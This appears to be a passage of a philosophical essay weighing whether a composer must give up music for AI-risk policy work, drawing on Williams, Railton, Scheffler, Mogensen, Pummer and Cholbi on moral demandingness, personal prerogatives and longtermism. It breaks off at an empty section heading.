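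A reader objected that becoming a better moral agent is also a project, and Lange's own measure strengthens that objection, since Mara has probably been trying to be a good person for longer than she has been composing. One reply is that she can pursue goodness in many ways, including as a music teacher who gives generously, but she can't be a composer without composing. That reply works as long as her moral project is general. But if she has worried about human extinction since she was a teenager and has long meant to do something about it, career conservatism gives her reasons both to stay in her career and to leave it, with no way to choose between them.

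### Doing the most good without always calculating

Utilitarians can accept much of what Williams and Wolf say about commitment and deny that it counts against their theory. In *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality*, Railton (1984) distinguishes the standard that makes an act right from the way a person decides what to do. Even if the right act is the one that does the most good, it doesn't follow that people should always try to calculate which act that is, because calculating can itself do harm. For example, a tightrope walker who stops to reflect on the value of concentrating may fall.

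Railton's main example is a married couple, Juan and Linda, who live apart and meet every other week. One week Linda seems depressed, and Juan makes an extra trip to see her. He knows that Oxfam could have used the fare to dig a well in a drought-stricken village, which would have done more good even allowing for Linda's unhappiness and his own guilt. By Railton's standard, the trip was wrong. But to have stayed at home, Juan would have to be less devoted to Linda, and he might then become cynical and self-centred and do less good over his life. Railton can therefore approve of Juan's character even though it sometimes leads him to do the wrong thing knowingly.

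Railton's reply works better for a train fare than for a career. Juan doesn't calculate from day to day, but Railton says that Juan would seek a different sort of life if he thought his present one morally indefensible. Choosing a career is a good time to ask whether a life is defensible, because there is time to think and thinking is unlikely to make the result worse. Mara could love her music wholeheartedly for years without calculating its consequences, and Railton's standard could still imply that she ought to take the fellowship. He does distinguish calling an act wrong from blaming the person who does it, so on his theory Mara might not deserve blame even if her choice is wrong.

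It is also doubtful whether his reply removes the alienation. Cocking and Oakley (1995), writing about friendship, argue that the problem lies not only in what a consequentialist thinks about when he acts but also in the dispositions that govern the friendship, including the conditions on which he would end it. A composer who will leave music as soon as it stops being for the best has a similarly conditional attachment, however rarely she thinks about the condition. *The Alienation Objection*, an introductory article, describes a second utilitarian strategy, on which direct concern for particular people and things is part of caring about the general good. Mara could then love her pupils for their own sake and still be a good utilitarian, but she would have to leave them if she could do more good elsewhere.

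Railton also answers that some distance from a ground project is healthy. People often form their projects young, under the influence of family or social class, and a person who never questions her projects gives up some of her autonomy. If Mara became a musician because her parents were musicians, the fellowship offer might be a good occasion to ask whether she still wants to be one, and she could decide that she does.

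### Constant emergency or standing demand

In another reply to Williams, reported by Mogensen, the philosopher Elizabeth Ashford argued in 2000 that morality is so demanding because the present world is "a constant emergency situation". Some people's vital interests are always under threat, and modern communications allow the well-off to help them at any time. Without extreme poverty, she thought, a person could be impartially beneficent and still keep their integrity.

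Railton had made a similar point with the example of disaster relief. In a country without organised relief, people everywhere might have to drop what they were doing when a disaster struck. Once the state pays for a competent service, volunteers who rush in will mostly get in its way. He concluded that the responsibility to prevent harm more often calls for supporting good institutions than for setting out alone to save the world. On this view, Mara could leave AI to competent regulators if there were any. If there aren't, she may have a duty to help create them, which she could do by voting, donating or taking the job.

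Venkatesh thinks Ashford misread Williams. On Venkatesh's reading, Williams objected that utilitarians must regard their own projects as dispensable, not that morality interrupts people too often. Even in a world without poverty or danger, a utilitarian composer would still see her music that way, and would simply be lucky that nothing required her to give it up.

Mogensen gives a different answer, and accepts Ashford's point that the objection is about demandingness. Perhaps a moral theory may be very demanding in terrible circumstances, so long as it is undemanding in what he calls morally normal worlds. He describes a world that looks normal, or better than normal, and shows that utilitarianism would be extremely demanding there. Everyone within a generation is equally rich, and every generation is the same size. Each generation decides how much of its output to consume and how much to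 invest for later generations. In each period, investments earn a return r and humanity has a constant chance δ of dying out. To maximise expected wellbeing across all generations, people should then save a share of output of approximately (r − δ) ÷ ηr, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer.

If r is 4%, δ is 0.1% and η is 1, the required savings rate is 97.5%. Each generation would have to live on a fortieth of what it produced, even though nobody was poor and there was no emergency. The rate never falls, because every later generation faces the same calculation.

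Some economists say the model is misleading because it omits productivity growth that would happen without extra saving, though one attempt at a more realistic model still gave saving rates of up to 50%. A higher value of η also lowers the rate, to about 49% in the simple model when η is 2. But that value strengthens the claims of today's poor. A person who spends $36,000 a year would have to give up as much as half of it to spare someone who lives on $360 a loss of 1%. Mogensen's example makes it harder to defend utilitarianism by blaming its demands on poverty and injustice. It doesn't prove that anyone owes such sacrifices, and many readers will take it as a reason to reject the theory.

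Preventing an AI catastrophe has something in common with both cases. The danger is new, and if the next few years settle it, the call for help resembles one in an emergency. Mogensen said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that if the present is a uniquely important time, people should perhaps use up all their resources now, and if it isn't, they may do better to invest and wait. MacAskill had published a paper arguing against the idea that we live at such a time, and Mogensen was working on a reply.

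On the other hand, the calculation of 80 lives doesn't depend on poverty or injustice. A rich and fair world of 8 billion people could build the same AI systems, and lowering the risk by one in 100 million would be worth just as much there. Better institutions might well make the systems safer, as Railton would expect. But if some new technology threatens extinction in every generation, each generation will face the demand again, as in Mogensen's model.

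If the danger from AI is both unusual and temporary, it is closer to an emergency. Ashford's reply is most plausible in that case, because people can accept a disruption in a crisis that they could not accept as a permanent way of life. Even so, Mara's position differs from that of the passer-by at the pond. Williams asked how much it matters that the people at risk are actual and present, rather than hypothetical, future or elsewhere. The 8 billion are actual people, but none of them is visibly in trouble, and the disaster may never come. The passer-by also returns to his old life afterwards, whereas Mara would miss her music for the rest of her life, even if the danger passed within five years.

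## Giving extra weight to one's own life, and whether high stakes override it

Williams objected to any weighing of Mara's music against other people's years of life. Scheffler (1994, first published 1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, accepted the weighing but proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which lets each person count her own life for more than a stranger's. Whether this lets Mara keep composing depends on how much more she may count her own life, and on whose lives she has to weigh against it.

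### How the prerogative works

Under Scheffler's theory, a person may choose whatever comes out best after she gives her own wellbeing its extra weight. In an example from Southan's summary of Mogensen's work, a mildly hungry person may eat even though someone else is hungrier. The prerogative is only a permission, so Mara may also set it aside and do what is impartially best.

According to Kagan, Scheffler defends the prerogative on the ground that a moral theory should reflect the natural independence of the personal point of view. People don't care about their plans in proportion to how much those plans matter to the world. Mara would still care about her music if she learned that the world had plenty of composers. This is a reason to let people give their own plans some extra weight, but it doesn't show how much.

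Mogensen writes the simplest version of the theory as a formula. An act is morally required of a person only if it maximises

*her own wellbeing + (1/k) × the total wellbeing of everyone else*

where k is a number greater than 1. If k is 10, Mara may treat one good year of her own life as equal to ten good years of other people's. The larger k is, the less morality can require of her.

The formula simplifies Scheffler's view, as Mogensen acknowledges. Scheffler let a person devote extra "energy and attention to his projects and commitments", and a project can matter to someone apart from her welfare. Mara might want to finish a requiem for a dead teacher even though writing it makes her miserable. Scheffler's version would let her give the requiem extra weight, but a formula that counts only wellbeing would not. Mogensen thinks his points also hold if a person's interests include such projects.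 Including them helps Mara only a little, because even doubling the size of her loss would only halve the k she needs.

### How much extra weight Mara would need

If Mara's switch lowers the risk by one in 100 million, it saves the 8 billion people alive now 3,200 years of life in expectation, while she gives up five years of her own. The gain outweighs her loss whenever 3,200 ÷ k is greater than 5, so she may decline only if k is at least 640. If her work lowers the risk by only one in 10 billion, the expected gain is 32 years, and a k of 6.4 is enough. If we return to the one in 100 million reduction and add the 10^16 future lives from Bostrom's estimate, at 80 years each, the expected gain is about 8 billion years, and k must be at least about 1.6 billion for her to decline.

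An ordinary rescue can help us judge whether such numbers are reasonable. Suppose a stranger will die unless Mara gives up some of her own life, and would live another 40 years if she did. The last column shows the most that morality could require her to give up at each value of k.

| Reduction in risk | People counted | Smallest k that lets Mara decline the switch | Most she could have to give up for one stranger |
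|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 billion | 8 billion alive now | 6.4 | 6 years 3 months |
| 1 in 100 million | 8 billion alive now | 640 | 23 days |
| 1 in 10 billion | 10^16 future people | 16 million | 79 seconds |
| 1 in 100 million | 10^16 future people | 1.6 billion | 0.8 seconds |

Few people think anyone must give up six years of life for one stranger, so a k of 6.4 is very modest. If Mara's effect is as small as one in 10 billion and only people alive now count, Scheffler's theory easily excuses her from changing careers.

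A k of 640 is harder to judge. Most of us would call someone callous if she let a stranger die to avoid losing a month of her own life. But for a person with 40 years left, losing 23 days equals, in expectation, a 1 in 640 chance of dying now, and many people would excuse a bystander who refused to enter a burning house at those odds. Both descriptions give the same k, so intuitions about rescue don't support a single value. A third test counts against Mara. With a k of 640, she would be allowed to let a ferry sink with 79 people aboard if saving them would take five good years from her life, and I suspect few readers would accept that.

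Choosing k is difficult even in cases that don't involve AI or the far future. In *Give Till It Hurts?*, Noggle (2009) imagines that learning the guitar is a quarter as important to him as his eyesight and that the lessons would cost $5,000. At $2 each, the same money could treat 2,500 people for trachoma, an infection that blinds its victims. To choose the guitar, he would have to give his own interests 10,000 times as much weight as theirs. Roughly speaking, someone with that prerogative could refuse to spend a dollar on water to save a stranger's $10,000 car from a fire.

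Noggle traces the problem to the philosopher James Fishkin. A principle strong enough to require us to save a life at a small sacrifice becomes overwhelming when we could save millions of lives that way. If we weaken it enough to avoid this, it hardly ever requires us to help. Arneson (2004), in *Moral limits on the demands of beneficence?*, likewise concluded that the prerogative gives no satisfying reason to limit what we owe to others.

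### Mogensen's dilemma

Noggle's multiplier of 10,000 is far smaller than those needed to justify refusing a sacrifice when far-future lives count. Mogensen considers a person who could lower the risk of extinction by slightly more than one in 100 million by giving up her life. On Bostrom's estimate of 10^16 future lives, she may refuse only if she values her own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's. Mara would lose only five years rather than 80, so she would need a multiplier 16 times as large to justify refusing.

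Bostrom also considered much larger futures, in which humanity spreads to other stars and minds run on computers. He gave these futures only a 1% chance and calculated that lowering the risk by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth 10^20 lives. By that calculation, a person would be free to keep her life only if her k were above 10^20.

A defender of the prerogative could say that a large k isn't unreasonable just because it is large. If a smaller k would oblige people to die for imperceptible reductions in risk, perhaps the larger one is correct. Mogensen answers by applying the same k to a different choice, in which n other people will certainly die unless someone helps them. Assuming that people may weigh a risk to their own lives only by its expected loss, a person with multiplier k may refuse to help if her risk of death is greater than n/k.

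With a k of 10^20, she could refuse to take a one-in-10-billion risk of death to save everyone alive. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves and MacAskill put the risk of dying on a 500-mile drive at about one in a million. At that rate, she could let 8 billion people die rather than be driven a tenth of a mile. Mogensen finds such a result incredible. Mara's k of 1.6 billion is less extreme, but it would still let her refuse to make the 500-mile drive even if doing so would save 1,500 people.

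A more flexible prerogative might avoid this. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) proposes one in which costs, values and reasons do not stand in a fixed proportion. A person might give slight extra weight to the risk of a drive and enormous extra weight to the loss of a vocation. She would then have to make the drive but could keep her music. Varying the weight in this way gives sensible results for small sacrifices, but not for Mara's. If the multiplier for a five-year loss were 1.6 billion, Mara could refuse to give up those years even to save 190 million people for certain.

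### A cap on total sacrifice

Noggle discusses three other philosophers who drop the multiplier and instead limit how much beneficence can require. Liam Murphy thinks a person need only do her fair share, meaning what she would have to contribute if everyone did their part. Brad Hooker thinks people should help those in greater need even when their sacrifices become significant in total over time, but need not sacrifice more than that. Garrett Cullity argues that we should also help people who are not desperate. If two long-lost sisters want to meet and I can reunite them by sending an email, I should send it. But it would make no sense to require me to help people get such goods if it were wrong for them to have those goods. Cullity concludes that beneficence cannot require people to give up the relationships, happiness and autonomy that make their lives good.

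Music is plausibly a good of this kind for Mara. If a neighbour could easily rescue her manuscripts from a flood, he should, which suggests that she does nothing wrong by having a life in music. But it could ordinarily be right to help her keep that life and still be right for her to give it up when 80 lives depend on it.

Noggle's own objection to caps on what beneficence can require is that they would sometimes permit ignoring a drowning child. In his example, Alice has already given as much as the cap requires when she passes a child drowning in a shallow pond, so she may walk on. Cullity replies that she could rescue the child and deduct the cost of her ruined clothes from her next donation. Noggle points out that she may have no donations left to deduct it from, for example if she has already spent 20 years working for Médecins Sans Frontières or given away a large inheritance.

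Mara has the opposite problem. She may be far below any reasonable cap today, but accepting the fellowship could take her past it in a single step, because she cannot give up two-fifths of a vocation and stop there, as a donor can stop giving at her limit. If the cap is four good years, she is permitted to decline even if switching were certain to save all 8 billion people. A cap that rose with the number of lives at stake would avoid that, but deciding how fast it should rise would reopen the argument over k.

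Noggle recommends treating beneficence as an imperfect duty, which requires a person to adopt an end rather than perform particular acts. He compares it to restoring a house. Jane can pass up some good opportunities to work on her bungalow and still be committed to it, but if she never spends any time or money on it, we will doubt that she cares. In his view, the welfare of others should be one of everyone's ground projects, so nobody is ever finished with it. Mara could therefore turn down the fellowship if she helped people substantially in other ways. Still, one refusal can be enough to show a lack of commitment. If the bungalow were on fire and Jane went to the cinema, we would conclude immediately that she didn't care about it. Mara's refusal is easier to excuse because her help would almost certainly make no difference to whether an AI catastrophe happened.

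### Very small chances for very many people

The figure of 3,200 years comes from adding up 13 seconds of expected life for each of 8 billion people. Some philosophers doubt that losses so small can be added up to outweigh a large loss to one person. In their standard example, from T. M. Scanlon, Jones is trapped under equipment at a television station and is receiving painful electric shocks. Rescuing him would interrupt a World Cup match for an hour. Many people think we should rescue him no matter how many viewers would be annoyed.

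If an expected 13 seconds is as trivial as an interrupted match, Mara's five years outweigh anyone's claim on her, however many people have one. Many non-consequentialists are sceptical about adding up small claims in this way. Curran (2022) argues in *Longtermism, aggregation, and catastrophic risk* that a plausible form of this scepticism conflicts with longtermism. Karri Heikkinen reaches a similar conclusion in a paper for the Global Priorities Institute, and thinks longtermists would do better to argue against the sceptics than to try to accommodate them.

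But a small chance of losing 40 years is not obviously like the certain loss of a little television. In *Staking Our Future*, a 2019 working paper, Mogensen compares saving one patient with vaccinating a whole population. Each vaccinated person gains only a tiny chance of avoiding death, yet the campaign will save millions of lives. He thinks nobody should take seriously a view that tells us to save the one patient no matter how many others would die.

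His example can be adapted to Mara's numbers. Suppose that by giving up five good years she could run a vaccination campaign that was certain to save 80 of the world's 8 billion people, though nobody could tell which 80. Each person's life expectancy would rise by the same 13 seconds. It would be strange if she were permitted to let 80 people die merely because she couldn't identify them.

The campaign is sure to save 80 people, while the fellowship in Mara's actual choice will almost certainly save nobody and has a tiny chance of saving everyone. A sceptic can therefore accept Mogensen's view about vaccines and still think Mara has more freedom than the campaigner, although each victim of an actual catastrophe would lose far more than 13 seconds. Greaves and MacAskill consider the treatment of tiny probabilities one of the weakest points in their case for longtermism, particularly when it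 is applied to individuals.

They also give four examples of people whose actions bring only a tiny expected benefit to any particular person: a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, a voter, a protester and someone deciding whether to cut her carbon emissions. They argue that in at least some of these cases the person clearly has a duty to act, and that the best explanation is how much is at stake overall. They concede that none of the four has to pass up a chance to save many identified people. Most of the four also give up little by acting. Voting takes an hour, and only the soldier risks losing as much as Mara or more. Perhaps he must fight, but his duty may depend on his compatriots sharing the danger rather than on the total amount of good he could do.

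### People who may never exist

Leaving out future people lowers the k that Mara needs from 1.6 billion to 640. Even if a future life counted for a thousandth of a present one, she would still need a k of 1.6 million.

Economists often discount future wellbeing by a fixed percentage each year, which leaves people in the far future with very little weight. Mogensen calculates that at a rate of just 1%, sparing one person today a one-in-a-million risk of death would be worth about as much as preventing 4 million billion deaths 5,000 years from now. Riedener, in *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, finds such discounting either unjustified or too weak to defeat the case for longtermism. He defends partiality on other grounds, arguing that our lives would be less authentic and less meaningful if we cared as much about people in the far future as about our contemporaries. This argument could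 help a composer whose work is for people she knows justify staying in her career, though Riedener thinks we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now.

In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen accepts that some futures would be better than others, perhaps vastly so, but doubts that this gives anyone a duty to bring a better one about. His main example is Hiroko, who has an infection. If she conceives now, her child will be born blind. If she waits a year, the infection will clear and she will have a different child, who can see. Mogensen assumes that blindness lowers a person's wellbeing, and invites readers who disagree to substitute another condition.

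Most people think Hiroko ought to wait. Mogensen agrees that waiting would be better, but argues that she may not have to. If a blind child were the only child she could have, she would be permitted to have that child or none. If she could have only a sighted child, she would again be permitted to have none. So it would be surprising if she were forbidden to have the blind child when she could have a sighted one instead.

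He admits that permissions do not always combine this way. You may break a lunch date to save someone's life at great personal risk, and you may play video games instead of taking that risk, but you may not break the lunch date to play video games. His comparison therefore only challenges people to explain why Hiroko must wait, if they think she must. He also thinks that raising the stakes does not settle the matter. If she may conceive without waiting once, she presumably may do so every time she faces the same choice, and over enough repetitions the total difference in value can grow without limit.

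Mogensen uses the distinction between requiring and permitting reasons to explain how so much value could fail to create a duty. He suggests that the prospect of a happy new life is a purely permitting reason, which can justify creating that life but can't make it a duty. This would explain why a couple may have another child even if this burdens their existing children, but would do nothing wrong by not having one. We do, however, have a requiring reason not to create miserable lives. Happy lives can still justify allowing humanity to continue, even though some future people will suffer terribly.

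On this view, the 10^16 future lives might excuse Mara for breaking a promise to finish a commission to work on AI policy, but they could never make it wrong for her to stay in her current career. Only the 8 billion people alive now, and perhaps future people whose lives would be miserable, could make staying wrong.

Climate change is a difficult case for this view. Greaves and MacAskill point out that nearly all the expected damage will fall on people who are not yet born, and that any serious climate policy will change who those people are. If we are never required to act so that different people with better lives will exist instead, it is hard to explain why governments must address climate change. A defender could point to the harm that people alive today will suffer, but that would justify a much weaker duty than most of us think governments have.

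### Whether high stakes create a duty

Greaves and MacAskill defend strong longtermism, the view that far-future effects matter most in the most important decisions people face today. They first argue that the options with the best long-term effects are the best options overall. That doesn't make those options obligatory, so they add the "stakes-sensitivity argument". They argue that a person ought to choose an option that is close to the best when a great deal of good is at stake, no serious moral constraint stands in the way, and any personal prerogatives are "comparatively minor". They think the most important decisions of our time meet all three conditions.

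The third condition protects people who would have to sacrifice a great deal. Greaves and MacAskill allow that a person may be permitted to save her own child no matter what else is at stake. In a footnote they compare their premise to Singer's moderate principle, and neither requires Mara to give up her vocation.

Yet they name career choice as one of the clearest cases in which prerogatives are minor, along with choosing where to donate money already set aside for charity. They accept that a career devoted to the long-term future might involve sacrifices, but think these are nowhere near those a person might have an absolute or near-absolute right to refuse. This test is weaker than the one in their premise. Losing five good years is much more than a minor sacrifice, though much less than losing a child. The accountant who moves to an AI policy institute probably passes both tests, while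 Mara passes only the weaker one. MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley (2021), in *The moral case for long-term thinking*, similarly argue that we must take up longtermist efforts because the personal costs are comparatively small, which is not true of Mara's.

Greaves and MacAskill could answer with their wartime example. They find it plausible that in such an emergency people lose their ordinary permissions to consume luxuries, live with their families and even avoid serious risks to their lives. The last two permissions are at least as important as Mara's permission to compose. If an AI catastrophe is a comparable emergency, hers might lapse too. But this goes beyond the argument they state, and it would need a further premise about how much people must sacrifice in a given emergency.

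An earlier version of their argument had no such restriction. According to Mogensen, they held that when the stakes are high, constraints and prerogatives tend to be insignificant in comparison, so a person ought to do what is best. This principle would apply to Mara, since five years is insignificant beside 8 billion. Mogensen rejects it because of cases like Jones's. He argues that with enough viewers, letting the match continue would produce the better outcome, but that we should still rescue Jones. The case also counts against the later version of the argument. Leaving Jones to suffer would require no sacrifice from the rescuer and violate no constraint, so that version also implies that we should leave him.

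Non-consequentialists may still face heavy demands concerning the long-term future. In *The paralysis argument*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) argue that because everyday actions have major long-term consequences that nobody can foresee, the usual constraints on doing harm imply that we should do as little as possible, which is absurd. They think the most promising way to avoid this conclusion is to accept a highly demanding duty of beneficence focused on the long term. If they are right, someone who rejects consequentialism so that Mara can keep her career could end up with a theory that requires her to give it up.

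Charlotte Unruh continued the dispute in her chapter of *Essays on Longtermism* (2025), edited by Greaves, Jacob Barrett and David Thorstad. She thinks the duty to help is limited from the start, so people may have some freedom not to take the best option even when it would require little sacrifice. She denies that we have a general duty to do the most good, which prerogatives then limit.

*In defense of stakes sensitivity*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, responds to Unruh with a case in which helping requires no sacrifice. Someone is drowning, and a bystander has a finger on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent for him to refuse to press it on the ground that he is personally committed to music rather than rescue. The post then adds a second button, which would support the arts, and lets him press only one. Some people may think it permissible to support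 the arts instead of saving one life, but hardly anyone would if the first button prevented a genocide.

These cases give good reason to doubt that personal commitments alone can justify ignoring enormous stakes. But the bystander loses nothing by pressing either button, and the principle the post defends applies only where prerogatives are minor. The post also distinguishes duty from what a good person would decide, all things considered, and argues that good people aim to do more than the minimum required of them. In that sense of "ought", Mara might agree that she ought to take the fellowship and still deny that it would be wrong to turn it down.

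## The freedom to choose one's own work

Scheffler's prerogative permits Mara to keep teaching music because switching would make her life worse. But some AI risk jobs pay well, and teaching music rarely does. Suppose the fellowship led to a secure post at three times her present income, and that no longer worrying about rent would more than make up for everything she would miss. Overall, her life would be better by the equivalent of one good year. The prerogative would then give her no reason to stay, because any extra weight she gives her own life would count in favour of switching, as do the lives of everyone else. Yet many people would still hesitate to say that she must become a policy analyst.

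### When helping others also pays

*Compensated Altruism and Moral Autonomy* (Pummer 2025) uses "compensated altruism" for cases in which helping others is also better overall for the helper. In its main example, you can spend decades working in medicine or as a musician. You would enjoy both equally, but medicine pays much more and would leave you better off. You would also save many lives as a doctor and none as a musician. Pummer thinks it is still morally permissible to choose music.

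The patients' need gives you a strong requiring reason to go into medicine. If you may nevertheless refuse, you must have a permitting reason, and it can't be a loss like losing your arms, because on balance you lose nothing. In Pummer's variant of the arms example, you save the stranger by letting rubble crush your arms, but you immediately receive robotic ones that are stronger, more dexterous and free of arthritis. He also imagines a musician who could spend two years setting up a company that brings medicine to developing countries, make a lot of money, and then return to music. He thinks declining is permissible in all these cases.

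Pummer considers five explanations and finds none sufficient. One is that the reward is uncertain, but in the example it is certain. Even a musician with an 80% chance of making $100 million from the company, and a 20% chance of gaining only slightly, seems free to say no. Another is that helping might be psychologically hard, but refusing would still seem permissible if she had accidentally swallowed a drug that made it easy. A third is that helping can involve burdens, meaning things that are bad in themselves even when later benefits outweigh them. Pummer replies that refusing would seem permissible even if we shrank these burdens almost to nothing, as long as the choice still made a significant difference to how your life unfolds.

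Personal projects explain more of the freedom to choose one's own work, since a musician who leaves music may lose a ground project, one that gives their life meaning. But Pummer thinks this freedom would remain even if helping interfered with no project, as it might for a school-leaver who hasn't settled on one. Mere preference can't explain the freedom, because it would also excuse someone who doesn't feel like pressing a button to save a stranger from a boulder, and that person must press it.

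Pummer mostly removes these factors one at a time, so several of them together might still explain our reaction to real cases. It is also hard to imagine someone who gives up music, misses it, and is still better off overall. Pay is a poor guide to whether someone would be better off. Mortimer's *What Makes Work Meaningful?* cites a study in which American workers would on average have given up as much as 23% of their future lifetime earnings for consistently meaningful work. For many people, a well-paid AI job would therefore still be a sacrifice, and the prerogative could still apply to them. Pummer's argument matters for those who would gain even after counting what their old work meant to them.

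### Red glasses and green glasses

Pummer's own explanation is the Feature Choice View. As long as nobody else's rights stand in the way, you have an autonomy-based permitting reason to choose between options if and only if they differ in their valuable features. Valuable features are those it is appropriate to value, promote, honour or admire, such as creativity, wealth or health. Your reason for choosing an option is stronger the more its valuable features differ from those of the alternatives, and the more you favour them. You favour a feature minimally if it plays some part in your choice, and maximally if you make it a central project of your life.

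A large difference between two options can support a strong permission even if you barely favour one of them, but a tiny difference can't, however strongly you favour one. The size of the difference depends on both how unlike the options are and how much time they take. Medicine and music are very unlike each other, and a career in either takes decades. Choosing between an hour of physiology and an hour of violin practice is a small matter because it involves only an hour, and so is choosing between careers as a violinist and a violist, because the two are so alike.

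Pummer describes a case in which the freedom to choose one's own work disappears. He imagines two careers that differ in only two ways. You would wear green-tinted glasses at work in one and red-tinted glasses in the other, and the green career would save many lives while the red one would save none. You will never care which colour you wear. Although the choice affects decades of your life, he finds it implausible that you have any significant permitting reason to choose red. The lives saved all count in favour of green, so to decline it you would need something valuable that the red career has and the green one lacks. The same reasoning applies if a child is drowning in a shallow pond and the only advantage of walking past is keeping your shoes clean. Even if you love your shoes, keeping them clean is not a strong reason to let the child drown.

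The well-paid Mara would lose something valuable by changing careers, since music is a central project of her life and policy analysis has little in common with composing. Pummer thinks that if music were your sole passion and the company would stop you from ever returning to it, you could refuse no matter how much better off you would be. A less devoted musician might have to accept if the change also made her much happier and healthier and brought her many deep friendships. On this view Mara may stay in music, though her permission to do so would be weaker if she could do the policy work for a year and then go back.

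Tomas, an invented machine-learning engineer at an online retailer, prepares data, trains models and finds out why they fail. A safety team in the same city offers him nearly the same work at the same pay, testing whether models deceive their users. His choice resembles the one between red and green glasses. He may be very fond of the retailer, but on Pummer's view that fondness can add little to the case for staying when the jobs are so similar. He probably has to accept unless he would lose something else by moving, such as the company of colleagues he has known for ten years.

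Pummer declines to say how we should measure differences between values, so it is unclear what counts as "nearly the same". A devoted violist might deny that playing the violin is nearly the same as playing the viola. Tomas could likewise insist that building something people use every day is quite different from looking for faults in it. On this view, he has to ask whether the two kinds of work are similar enough, but neither he nor his critics are given a method for answering.

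Mortimer gives personal commitments a smaller role. Following the philosopher Ruth Chang, he holds that a commitment can decide between jobs only when they are on a par, meaning that each is better in some respects and neither is better overall, but they are not equally good. In his example, a worker chooses a disability rights group over a mosquito-net charity because she has committed herself to disability rights. If policy work is better for Mara and far better for others, it is not on a par with composing, and her devotion can't make music the choice she has most reason to make. Pummer can agree, since a permitting reason only stops a choice from being wrong, so Mara could be permitted to stay in music even if doing so is a mistake.

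### As the lives multiply

Pummer's doctor would save "many" lives, but he doesn't say how many it would take for the musician to lose her permission to choose music. The difference between the careers and her love of music both strengthen that permission regardless of how many people need help, but the opposing reason grows with their number. In his 2023 book, *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer argues that it is wrong to save fewer strangers rather than more. According to Sinclair's *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, he also holds there that requiring reasons add up across people and weaken as the chance of success falls.

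Mara's fellowship would save 80 lives in expectation, as many as a doctor who saved two people a year for 40 years. Anyone who thinks the musician may turn down a career in medicine therefore has some reason to think Mara may turn down the fellowship. The comparison is inexact, because Pummer also thinks it can matter how the risk of failure is distributed among the people who need help, and Mara's switch would save either everyone or no one.

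If future people count, the figure becomes 100 million lives. In a comparable case, a musician would be the only person able to develop a vaccine that saved 100 million people, and developing it would make her richer. Hardly anyone would excuse her for writing songs instead. This suggests that the permission has a limit, as we should expect if the reason to choose one's own work has a fixed strength while the reason to save lives grows with each life. A defender could reply that some permissions hold however many lives are at stake, or deny that lives can be added together. Pummer's remark about the musician with a sole passion doesn't commit him to either reply, because it concerns how much she herself would gain.

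The view is hard to accept even when only one life is at stake. In another of Pummer's cases, you are driving to an interview that would start your career in music. You mildly prefer music to medicine, although medicine would be better for you. You can save a life by slowing down to donate $1, but you would then miss the interview. You will never have another chance to help anyone. Pummer thinks you may drive on. He thinks it would be wrong to do so if you were driving a stranger to the stranger's interview, because shaping one's own life is especially significant.

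Many readers will find the first verdict hard to accept, especially if the dollar would save a ferry with 79 people aboard. Yet they may accept that a musician need not become a doctor who would save just as many. She must give up music to save them in both cases, but the patients need decades of her labour, while the passengers need only a dollar and a missed appointment. If that difference explains the contrast, the musician is free to choose music partly because saving the patients would take up her working life, a reason the Feature Choice View does not include. Mara's switch also requires years of labour, so this explanation would help her.

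People who are permitted to keep their careers still have a duty to help others. Sinclair reports that Pummer thinks a significant proportion of people must spend at least 10% of their time and money helping others. Those who give only this minimum must use it in the most cost-effective way available. For Mara, this might mean half a day a week and a tenth of her income.

Sinclair doubts that requiring reasons are as common as Pummer believes. He thinks failing to help someone is the same kind of wrong as ignoring the child in the pond only if one has engaged with that person's plight. In his example, George dials a wrong number and the stranger who answers loses consciousness during the call. George must call an ambulance, even from another state. A cyclist who fails to notice a child near a dangerous river has not done the same kind of wrong, though the cyclist is much closer to the child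 than George is to the stranger.

If Sinclair is right, many people who have never thought about AI risk need no permission to ignore it. Mara might need permission, because she has spent months reading about the danger. But a rule that binds only people who have paid attention gives others a reason to avoid learning about the risk. Sinclair acknowledges the reply that failing to engage can itself be wrong.

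### Careers and marriages

Cholbi defends a similar freedom by comparing careers with marriages. He calls a choice identity-based when it concerns who we are and who we will become. In his example, Stella adores Truman and asks him to marry her, and her family and friends all hope he will accept. Truman likes her, but the marriage would devastate him. Cholbi thinks Truman has no duty to accept, even though accepting would do more good than refusing. He argues that work shapes a life at least as much as marriage does, so people may choose careers largely by their own values, tastes and goals, unless the career is wrong in itself, such as an assassin's. Pummer believes the Feature Choice View supports this conclusion.

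Truman's misery complicates the example because a prerogative could excuse him for that reason alone. But if he would be slightly happier with Stella than without her, he would still seem free to refuse. That is better evidence for Cholbi's view, and it also supports the well-paid Mara's case.

But marriages differ from careers in ways that weaken the comparison. Stella presumably wants Truman to love her, and he can't do that out of duty. A patient mainly wants a surgeon who is competent, and seldom minds why the surgeon chose the job. Most occupations exist because other people need something done, so asking what a career does for strangers is less odd than asking what a marriage does for them. Less is also at stake in Cholbi's example, since Truman's refusal would make Stella and her relatives unhappy but wouldn't kill anyone. If the marriage were the only way to end a war, fewer people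 would dismiss the idea that he ought to marry her.

The argument is also weaker for people who don't identify with their work, a situation Cholbi says we tend to regard as unfortunate. An accountant who works for the salary and cares most about her garden can hardly say that leaving a retailer for an AI policy institute would change who she is.

Cholbi applies this freedom to careers but not to jobs. A career is a kind of work, while a job is a particular arrangement for earning a living from it. Lionel Messi's career was football, and his job when Cholbi wrote was playing for Barcelona. Jobs must instead meet the standard of doing one's fair share. Mara's change of career is therefore optional, but Tomas can't justify refusing the safety team by saying his career is his own business. Pummer's glasses case led to much the same result.

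The line between careers and jobs is sometimes hard to defend. Cholbi counts a biochemist's choice between laboratory research and lobbying for a drug company as a choice of job, not career, though the two have almost nothing in common day to day. Pummer's view handles this case better because it depends on how much the work differs, not on whether both jobs belong to the same profession.

### A duty that nobody may enforce

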